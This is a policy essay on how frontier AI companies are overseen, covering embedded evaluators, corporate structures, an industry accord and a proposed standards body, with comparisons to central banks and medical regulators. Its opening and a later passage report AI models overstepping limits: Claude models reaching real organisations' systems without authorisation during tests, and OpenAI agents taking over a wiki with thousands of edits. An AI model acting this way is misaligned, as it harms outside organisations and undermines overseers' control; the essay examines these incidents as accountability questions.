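After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it announced that it had found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet.

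Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Among them was a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

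Anthropic deserves credit for looking when nobody had accused it, correcting itself and telling the organisations concerned. But it had overlooked the January incident for about seven months, and began looking only because a rival had been caught. The fourth case was found because an outsider had asked for records, which is a good argument for outside checks even at a company that wants to find its own mistakes. The final search also relied on Claude to review Claude models' behaviour. That may be unavoidable with millions of records, but it is a weakness if the models share blind spots.

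Anthropic's explanations changed too. In a letter to Congress, quoted by Calvin, the company attributed the incidents to the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retracted this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

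### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei announced embedded evaluators as his answer to the problem of checking a company's conduct. He said they would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff and, as Nolan reported, could publish without the company's editorial control.

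The first team of evaluators started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff with company equipment and desks, but adds that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the evaluators see it on the public's behalf and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

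The early results show the value and the limits of this access. In November, after seeing private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which contradicted Anthropic's own conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it shows. Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, had warned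 in September that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of "opaque judgment".

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four groups good choices but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, because each group can access only what its study needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction protects against gossip, but it could also keep out the evidence that matters most for safety culture, such as an engineer's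 account of a warning that a manager ignored.

Money is less of a problem with METR than one might expect, because it takes no payment from the companies for such assessments. It does accept free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Other arrangements look more commercial. For example, Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which reminds Mowshowitz of contract work.

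*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) dismisses METR's evaluation of Anthropic as a sham. METR is small, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of the companies' employees. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right about the ties, but METR has told Anthropic that the company's report was inadequate and that the company may have missed its own threshold, which a captured inspector usually would not do. The criticism is stronger on METR's lack of authority. METR cannot stop a training run or a release, and Anthropic can end its access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as a voluntary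 agreement before statute made it binding.

### When a charge of bad faith is fair

Accusing a company of bad faith means claiming that particular people knew one thing and said or did another. An accident, a broken promise or a profit cannot establish that. It would take evidence such as an internal message admitting that a public assurance is false, proof that managers hid an accident from the people it had harmed, or retaliation against staff who raised the alarm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Enforcing it is a reason for suspicion but could have an ordinary legal motive.

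By this standard, Anthropic's letter to Congress is not enough to show bad faith. It was wrong in a way that suited the company, but Anthropic corrected it, and nobody has shown that the people who wrote it didn't believe it at the time. An episode at OpenAI is more troubling. Nolan reports that researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, which the company had kept quiet about. Whether that was bad faith depends on who at OpenAI knew, when they found out, and whether they told the wiki's owners.

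The new contracts could make such questions easier to settle. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had made such a request anyway, that would be much better evidence of bad faith than the letter or the silence about the wiki.

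## Do the companies' own constraints bind them?

METR and Apollo can tell the public that a company ignored a warning, but they cannot make the company act on it. Only somebody who can overrule the chief executive can do that. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures that, at least on paper, give this power to people who answer to a mission as well as to investors, while Google DeepMind has an ordinary corporate parent.

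### The trust that chooses Anthropic's directors

As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance profit against its mission. This duty lets its directors put safety before profit but hardly makes them do so. If they hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, a shareholder who sues them has a weaker case than at an ordinary company. But the law gives little help to anyone who thinks the directors are not cautious enough. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and in a company of Anthropic's size they need about $2 million worth of shares to do it.

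The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Anthropic announced it in September 2023 and called it an experiment. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, at first a minority of the board and now a majority.

The trustees can replace directors, the directors can dismiss Amodei, and Amodei runs the company. The trustees cannot halt a training run or a release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and a model could be on sale before they had finished. The trust is better suited to correcting managers who have drifted from the company's mission over a year or two than to quickly stopping a bad decision.

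The people affected by Anthropic's models have no part in choosing the trustees. Pettit could count the trust as a check on the company's executives, but not as one the public shares in.

Shareholders can also take the trustees' power away. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats. This is a reasonable safeguard, because the trustees pick their own successors and nobody else could otherwise remove them if they became incompetent. But it also lets shareholders, who lose the most money from caution, abolish the body that insists on it if they are nearly united.

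Since the flotation, the trust's protection depends largely on whether the founders' 50.1% of the votes on general matters also counts towards an amendment. If it does, abolishing the trust would take both the founders and a good many outside investors. That protects the trust from impatient fund managers, but less well from an alliance of founders and investors, which is most likely to form if the trust's directors try to dismiss a popular chief executive.

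### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors did try to enforce the company's constraints. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board also controlled a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The board's duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

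OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors concluded he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave the public almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before everyone else. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

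Nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman. They lost because the staff could rebuild the company elsewhere with Microsoft's money and computers, leaving the board in charge of a company without employees. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is a weak constraint if the staff won't accept its decision.

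The episode tests safety powers less directly than critics sometimes suggest, because the directors were not trying to stop a model. A law firm that the new board hired to review the affair found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. If so, the loss of trust is harder to separate from safety. The directors also handled the matter badly. More staff might have stood by them if they had set out their evidence on the first day.

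Anthropic's trust is in one respect more likely to survive such a fight, because its trustees choose most of the directors and investors know this in advance. But Anthropic's employees own shares too, and any rival would gladly hire them. If the directors dismissed Amodei to slow the company down, the outcome would depend heavily on whether its researchers agreed with the decision.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

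OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. At the time, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove all the corporation's directors regardless of the size of its stake.

The new arrangement is stricter than ordinary public benefit status in one way, because the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide a question of safety or security. The Foundation's safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chaired at the time of the restructuring, can order the company to take precautions and can halt a release.

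OpenAI negotiated these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whom it had to satisfy before it could restructure. They had this power because state officials supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity. Public officials therefore bargained for some of the firmest constraints on OpenAI, and they can object if the company abandons them. Anthropic began as a company, so no charity regulator has had the same power over it.

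When the new structure began, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so to overrule the corporation they would mostly have to overrule themselves. Kolter was the exception, which is why his committee deserves particular attention. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Saachi Jain attributed the decision to the company's own standards rather than to an order from the committee. The committee may not have needed to act, or its existence may have made managers more careful, but its power remains untested in public.

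### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. The lab belongs to Alphabet, a company with no public benefit status, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils and a published safety framework, but Alphabet can overrule the councils and rewrite the framework.

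Google dropped one of its constraints without needing anyone else's agreement. In 2018 it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the promise from its AI principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

The arrangement does have the advantage of making a delay easier. Alphabet makes enormous profits from advertising, so it could afford one more easily than a company whose whole income depends on its latest model, and Page and Brin could order one without asking other shareholders. That is a reason to hope the two of them will be cautious, but it gives nobody else a way to require caution.

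### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

If each company's internal checks depend on its own owners, the companies might instead bind each other. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four steps that companies should take:

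- Set up internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
- Have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed.

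Each step is a check on the ones before it, and the last refers the problem to the company's own board. How much that helps varies greatly between companies. At Anthropic, the trust chooses most of the directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Under the accord, the company also hires the auditor, who has no power to stop a release.

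Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they cannot see inside each other's laboratories. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because a disaster at one company could bring stricter rules on all of them.

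The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is now to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

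Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. It could still get into legal trouble for lying about its compliance, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. That gives the accord slightly more force than a private promise, but a company can still openly announce that it has changed its mind, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

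The dates are still an improvement. In January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and whether the findings will be published, and a company that can't answer would at least be embarrassed.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want something more permanent, a standards body. They had begun discussing it before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Demis Hassabis suggested the idea and proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

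*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight of the authority, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In late September, they hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still considering who might run it and had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

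According to a fuller account in Chinese by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself, which CAISI already does for the government. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Her appointment would bring expertise, but the head of one evaluator would then be advising the body that accredits evaluators.

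FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. Its authority comes from a 1938 law that let brokers regulate themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator of financial markets. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the law was passing through Congress, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its punishments and can remove its officers.

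In 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that kind of government power without supervision. The AI companies are thus copying FINRA's self-regulation without the public oversight it needs to work, both legally and in practice.

### For and against the plan

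The best argument for going ahead anyway is that a private body could act sooner than Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a public regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None is law, and most of the measures in the toughest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Several new generations of models could appear in that time. Within weeks, a private body could publish a standard for reporting incidents, and the people who know most about how AI agents escape from tests already work for its founders.

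A later law could build on its work. Two of the three bills rely on independent organisations to verify models, and a regulator could take over an existing list of accredited auditors and a tested set of rules. The signatories of the White House accord accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite voluntary bank supervision as a forerunner of legal supervision. Under that system, a New York clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled the ones that failed.

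One objection to the plan is that an AI company could leave the new authority and lose only some reputation, whereas a broker that FINRA expels loses the right to do business with the public. The AI company could even keep its customers if its model was the best on the market. The founders could try to penalize a company that broke the rules, for example by refusing to do business with it, but an agreement among rivals to shut out another rival is the sort of agreement that competition law forbids. A statute protects FINRA from that charge.

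Other critics fear that the authority will be too strong. If the three leading companies decide which models count as frontier models and what tests those models must pass, they could set requirements that only large companies can afford. Developers of open models worry most about this, according to 李, although neither they nor Meta were likely to face the first round of assessments.

These two criticisms are partly at odds, since a body that cannot punish anyone cannot keep rivals out of the market either. But both could come true in sequence. The authority might begin as a club with no penalties, and governments and large customers might later require its certificate, which would give it real power over competitors who had no say in its rules. A law that adopted its standards would first need to open them to outsiders.

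The authority could also delay the law it is supposed to prepare for. 李 reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that the same companies and Microsoft founded in 2023, observed that companies and politicians sometimes answer public worry by creating a new organisation. The companies could reduce this suspicion by asking Congress for a public regulator with power over their own authority. Amodei's November principles go some way towards that.

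### Rost's six dimensions

Supporters and critics of self-regulation often judge it by different standards, which makes their arguments hard to compare. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the same six questions to six ways of governing AI, including frontier companies' voluntary commitments and safety policies. He rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The last column below gives his ratings for American regulation of medical devices that use AI, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse or recall a product.

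| Dimension | Rost's question, in short | Voluntary commitments | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected accept the reasons given for decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Failing | Adequate |
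| Subsidiarity | Does each decision belong to the lowest level that can make it well? | Strained | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement survive if one part failed? | Failing | Strained |

The voluntary commitments did worst of the six arrangements. Rost accepts that the companies have done more for safety than any law required and that they may be acting in good faith. He objects that they define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

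Rost designed the framework and made these judgements alone, and he asks other analysts to test them. At least one rating seems too lenient. His question about corrigibility concerns outside mechanisms, and he rates Britain's AI Security Institute as "failing" on it because the institute cannot block a model. No outsider could block one under the companies' voluntary commitments either, yet he rates those as "strained" because the companies can correct themselves. He acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably rate them "failing".

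The four failures in the table also overlap, and are closer to one large gap than to four separate defects. The commitments fail on accountability because nobody outside the companies can impose consequences, and on non-domination because the people affected cannot overturn a decision. Giving an outside body the power to halt a release would improve both ratings.

Rost's April 2026 description of self-reporting with no external check is now out of date at Anthropic, where embedded evaluators have since arrived. METR can see a great deal and publish much of it, which might raise accountability from failing to strained. It would do little for non-domination, since the people affected still cannot change a decision they dislike.

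### Who can say no at Anthropic?

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask three questions of any company that builds frontier AI. Who inside the company can say no to a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? Anthropic is a good test case for these questions because it has published so much.

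At Anthropic, the people who can block a model's release are mostly the people who approve it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in October 2024, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan became the responsible scaling officer that month. The company therefore identified who made the decision and from what date, which is more than many companies offer. Amodei has also used his power to halt work, most recently when he delayed the next model's pretraining. But both men are founders with very large shareholdings. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on their going ahead.

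Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no AI laboratory had described an outsider with the power to stop any of its actions. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of management but act only through the directors they choose. Governments have legal powers, but these do not come from any constraint Anthropic built. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could begin with a contract giving a supervisor the right to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. Anthropic could sign such a contract without waiting for Congress, though this would give its rivals an advantage if they did not do the same.

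The third question has the least satisfactory answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. They admit that no particular ratio is safe, because a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. The important question is whether a company starts building on a model before anyone has resolved the doubts about it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out two to three months later, in October and November. The comparison is rough, since METR's small staff was reviewing a long document and Anthropic does its own checks much sooner. But if outside reviewers need months and Anthropic waits only its promised 14 days before using a new model for further research, the next model will usually be well under way before they report. Anthropic has not said what unresolved finding would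 make it wait longer.

### Powers that nobody has seen used

The best evidence that these constraints bind would be a case in which someone used one against a company's commercial interest and the company obeyed. For example, Anthropic's trust might replace directors who had approved a reckless release. Kolter's committee might halt a model that Altman wanted to sell, even as OpenAI lost customers to Google. The new standards authority might refuse to certify a model from one of its founders. A chief executive's voluntary delay is welcome, but it doesn't show that anyone else could have made him wait.

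An unused power is harder to interpret. Managers may be careful not to trigger it because they believe it would be used, or it may be so weak that nobody dares to try it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but had never used the strongest when the bank collapsed in 2023.

A company could test its constraints before a dangerous model appears by rehearsing a stop with outside observers present, as banks and power stations rehearse emergencies. The committee or supervisor would order a training run to halt, and the observers would record how long it took, who objected and whether anyone found a way round the order. The rehearsal would show whether the person with the power to order a stop knows whom to call, and whether the staff would follow the instruction, which OpenAI's directors discovered too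 late in 2023. It could not show that the company would obey with billions of dollars at stake, because a rehearsal costs little compared with abandoning a model.

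## What central banks and doctors show about expert power granted by law

Democracies already let some unelected experts make decisions that affect everybody. Central bankers can raise the cost of a mortgage or put builders out of work, and medical regulators can end a doctor's career. A defender of the AI companies can fairly ask why people accept these experts but object to Amodei. Part of the answer is that a legislature gave central bankers and medical regulators their jobs, which is a reply to Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. But legislatures can also hand over power unwisely, or on terms that later stop working. Five features help in comparing one case with another:

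- who granted the power
- how narrow its purpose is
- whether outsiders can measure success
- who can punish or remove the experts
- who bears the harm if they fail

### Why governments give up control of interest rates

When a central bank lowers interest rates, borrowing gets cheaper, people spend more and firms hire more workers. If rates stay too low, prices start to rise faster, but often only after a year or more. A government that controlled interest rates could therefore cut them before an election, and the resulting inflation might not appear until afterwards.

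President Nixon wanted Arthur Burns, who chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), to cut interest rates ahead of the 1972 election, and Burns reportedly gave in. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Clinton had six.

Many such contacts are innocent, since a president in a recession may simply want advice. Drechsel therefore built a statistical model that assumes political pressure was the main cause of the burst of contacts in late 1971. Using this model, he estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over the next decade, with no clear gain in output or jobs. The estimate depends on that assumption about 1971, and Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold that year. But Drechsel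 found similar effects when he added President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977. A government can have good reason to make a promise and later have good reason to break it, which economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and unions and employers agree on wages that fit. The government can then allow 5%, which makes labour cheaper and creates jobs for a while. But if the unions see this coming, they will ask for wages that fit 5% from the start, and the country will get the higher inflation without the extra jobs. The government would do better if it could bind itself to its promise. One way is to give control of interest rates to people who face no election and whose reputations depend on keeping prices stable.

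### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks legislatures have given unelected officials too much power. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that officials' independence is better justified when politicians would struggle to keep a promise that most of the public wants kept. Expertise alone can't justify it, he says, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

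Time inconsistency runs through all of government, so Tucker adds further conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list from his book *Unelected Power* (2018). A legislature should give power to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

- it can specify a goal and check whether the agency is meeting it
- the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled
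- the agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge them
- the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values
- society can give officials enough esteem to make them want to stick to the goal

Tucker would also leave decisions to a committee whose members each have one vote and serve long, overlapping terms, and no single politician could appoint them all. But he relies most on the clear goal. In *Unelected Power*, the slides for a 2018 lecture, Tucker (2018) gives examples of American laws that lack one. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves officials to decide how much risk the public should bear.

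Many agencies fail Tucker's conditions, including some in his former field. He calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors insist they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition. Legislators therefore can't judge the supervision until a bank has failed.

### Does independence keep inflation down?

In the early 1990s economists scored how much independence the law gave each central bank and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower inflation. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used a newer index covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top would eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 in a developing one.

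The dispute is over whether legal independence causes low inflation. Voters who hate inflation might support an independent central bank and also elect governments that keep prices stable, in which case the law would do little. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that central bankers fight inflation consistently only where a powerful group, usually the financial sector, protects them from the political consequences. If he is right, a country that copies the law without such a group may see no lasting benefit. Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that the usual scores of independence measure legal rules rather than how central banks and governments behave.

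Athanasopoulos and his colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the reforms with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes reform more likely but should not otherwise affect inflation. They still found an effect, though they acknowledge that economists have not reached a consensus. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque found that reforms also made central banks more disciplined and more credible. Their study adds less evidence than it seems to, because it covers the same number of countries over the same years as the Athanasopoulos study and shares an author with it. Drechsel's study is more useful because it follows one country over time, so differences between national cultures can't explain its results. Independence probably reduces inflation, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

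The details of the law may matter more than its general spirit. *When central banks buy bonds*, a Bank of England speech by Posen, described research in which only two legal provisions predicted inflation: whether the government can dismiss the governor without cause, and whether it can force the central bank to buy government debt.

### When the job outgrew the mandate

After the 2008 financial crisis, many central banks cut interest rates almost to zero and could not cut them much further. They created money to buy enormous quantities of government bonds, hoping to lower long-term rates too. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) accept that this may have helped weak economies, but object that it made rich owners of financial assets richer while poorer savers earned almost nothing on their deposits.

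Doing nothing would also have hurt people, above all those who would have lost their jobs. But choosing between savers and the unemployed is the sort of decision Tucker wants politicians to make. The American economist Larry Summers told him in 2017 that the old argument for independence had lost its force, since the main problem was now too little inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have found the stimulus hard to provide, because savers vote, and that nobody would have trusted them not to inflate away the government's debts. Inflation surged in 2022, which makes Summers's point look dated.

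Tucker does agree that the usual defence of central banks no longer covered their new powers. He thinks a central bank should consult elected politicians before using a legal power in a way that no legislator imagined, and that the European Central Bank should have done so. The economists at Money and Banking still favour an independent Fed, but think its emergency lending and new tools made the threats to its legitimacy much worse.

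### The doctors' bargain

Doctors had a broader grant of power than central bankers. Under the Medical Act of 1858, Parliament set up the General Medical Council (GMC) to keep a register of qualified doctors and strike off the unfit. *Doctors Behaving Badly* (Case, 2025) describes the arrangement as an unwritten bargain. Doctors controlled the council and decided what counted as misconduct, and the state rarely interfered as long as they kept their colleagues in order. *Policing the profession* adds that doctors dealt with much poor practice informally, by speaking to the colleague concerned. The GMC had no main objective in law until 2002, when it was given the objective of protecting the health and safety of the public.

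Most doctors deserved the trust this bargain placed in them, but the bargain still failed patients. At a children's heart unit in Bristol, 30 to 35 more babies died between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit. The public inquiry concluded in 2001 that the staff were not bad people and had "cared greatly about human suffering", but that some did not realize how badly they were doing.

In January 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry under the judge Janet Smith found that he had killed at least 215, and the government later put the number at around 250. Shipman had been convicted of drug offences in 1976 after becoming addicted to the painkiller pethidine, and the General Medical Council had let him go on practising. A kind person might give a sick young colleague another chance, and the doctors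 who made that decision had no reason to suspect him of murder.

Smith did not blame the GMC for the deaths, because nobody had given it the information that might have exposed Shipman, according to The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients*. But she concluded that the GMC had failed in its main purpose of protecting patients and had, to a very significant degree, "acted in the interests of doctors". The Independent's *Shipman inquiry damns doctors watchdog*, from December 2004, also quotes her view that many doctors thought the GMC was supposed to represent them. She doubted that the GMC's own reforms had changed this culture enough.

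### How doctors lost control of their regulator

The UK government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007) rejected arguments that Shipman was unique, that a future killer would get round any new rules and that tighter control would damage patients' trust in their doctors. The government still thought that this trust was well placed in the vast majority of cases. It accepted Smith's recommendations that elected doctors should lose their majority on the GMC and that the council should answer directly to Parliament. Disciplinary panels would also use the civil standard of proof, which requires only that an allegation is more likely than not to be true.

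The council now has equal numbers of doctors and lay people. Doctors must show every five years that they are still fit to practise. The GMC used to both investigate and judge doctors, but since June 2012 a separate tribunal service within it has held the hearings, as the Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1* explains. Another public body, the Professional Standards Authority, can appeal to the courts if a tribunal is too lenient. Judges used to defer to tribunals on how serious a doctor's misconduct was. Case examined 40 of these appeals from 2017 to 2024, some brought by the GMC itself, and found that in many the judges had decided the question for themselves.

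Doctors still have a good deal of influence. At least one sits on every tribunal, and the GMC writes the guidance on penalties. Outside control has not ended the scandals either. A court jailed the breast surgeon Ian Paterson in 2017 for inventing or exaggerating cancer risks. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* reports that over 500 women had unnecessary operations. He did much of the harm before the later reforms took effect, but the inquiry into his case concluded that the system still did not protect patients properly.

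### How the AI companies compare

| Feature | Central banks | British doctors before the reforms | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the power? | The legislature | Parliament | Nobody; they built it up as private businesses |
| How narrow is the purpose? | Stable prices, sometimes jobs and sound banks too | Registering and disciplining doctors | Whatever each company chooses |
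| Can outsiders measure success? | Easily for inflation, poorly for sound banks | Poorly | Fairly well for abilities, poorly for safety |
| Who can punish or remove the experts? | Legislators can change the law, and politicians choose successors | Mainly other doctors | Mainly founders, directors and investors |
| Who bears the harm? | Workers, savers and borrowers, most of whom can vote | Patients | People anywhere, including those who never use AI |

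The AI companies look worst on where their power comes from, but they can cite the Bank of England as a precedent. Private shareholders owned the Bank from 1694 until Parliament nationalised it in 1946, and for much of that time it took on public duties before anyone had worked out what those duties should be. The Federal Reserve announced a numerical inflation target only in 2012, 99 years after Congress created it. If Parliament and Congress had waited for a clear goal and a tested theory, neither Britain nor the United States would have had a central bank when it needed one.

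A defender can add that AI also exposes politicians to Nixon's temptation. A president might push for the release of a powerful model to lift the economy before an election, when the damage would come only after he had left office. Few legislators have the technical knowledge to judge that damage. A company that plans for the long term could refuse, and Anthropic's structure partly resembles a central bank's, since trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

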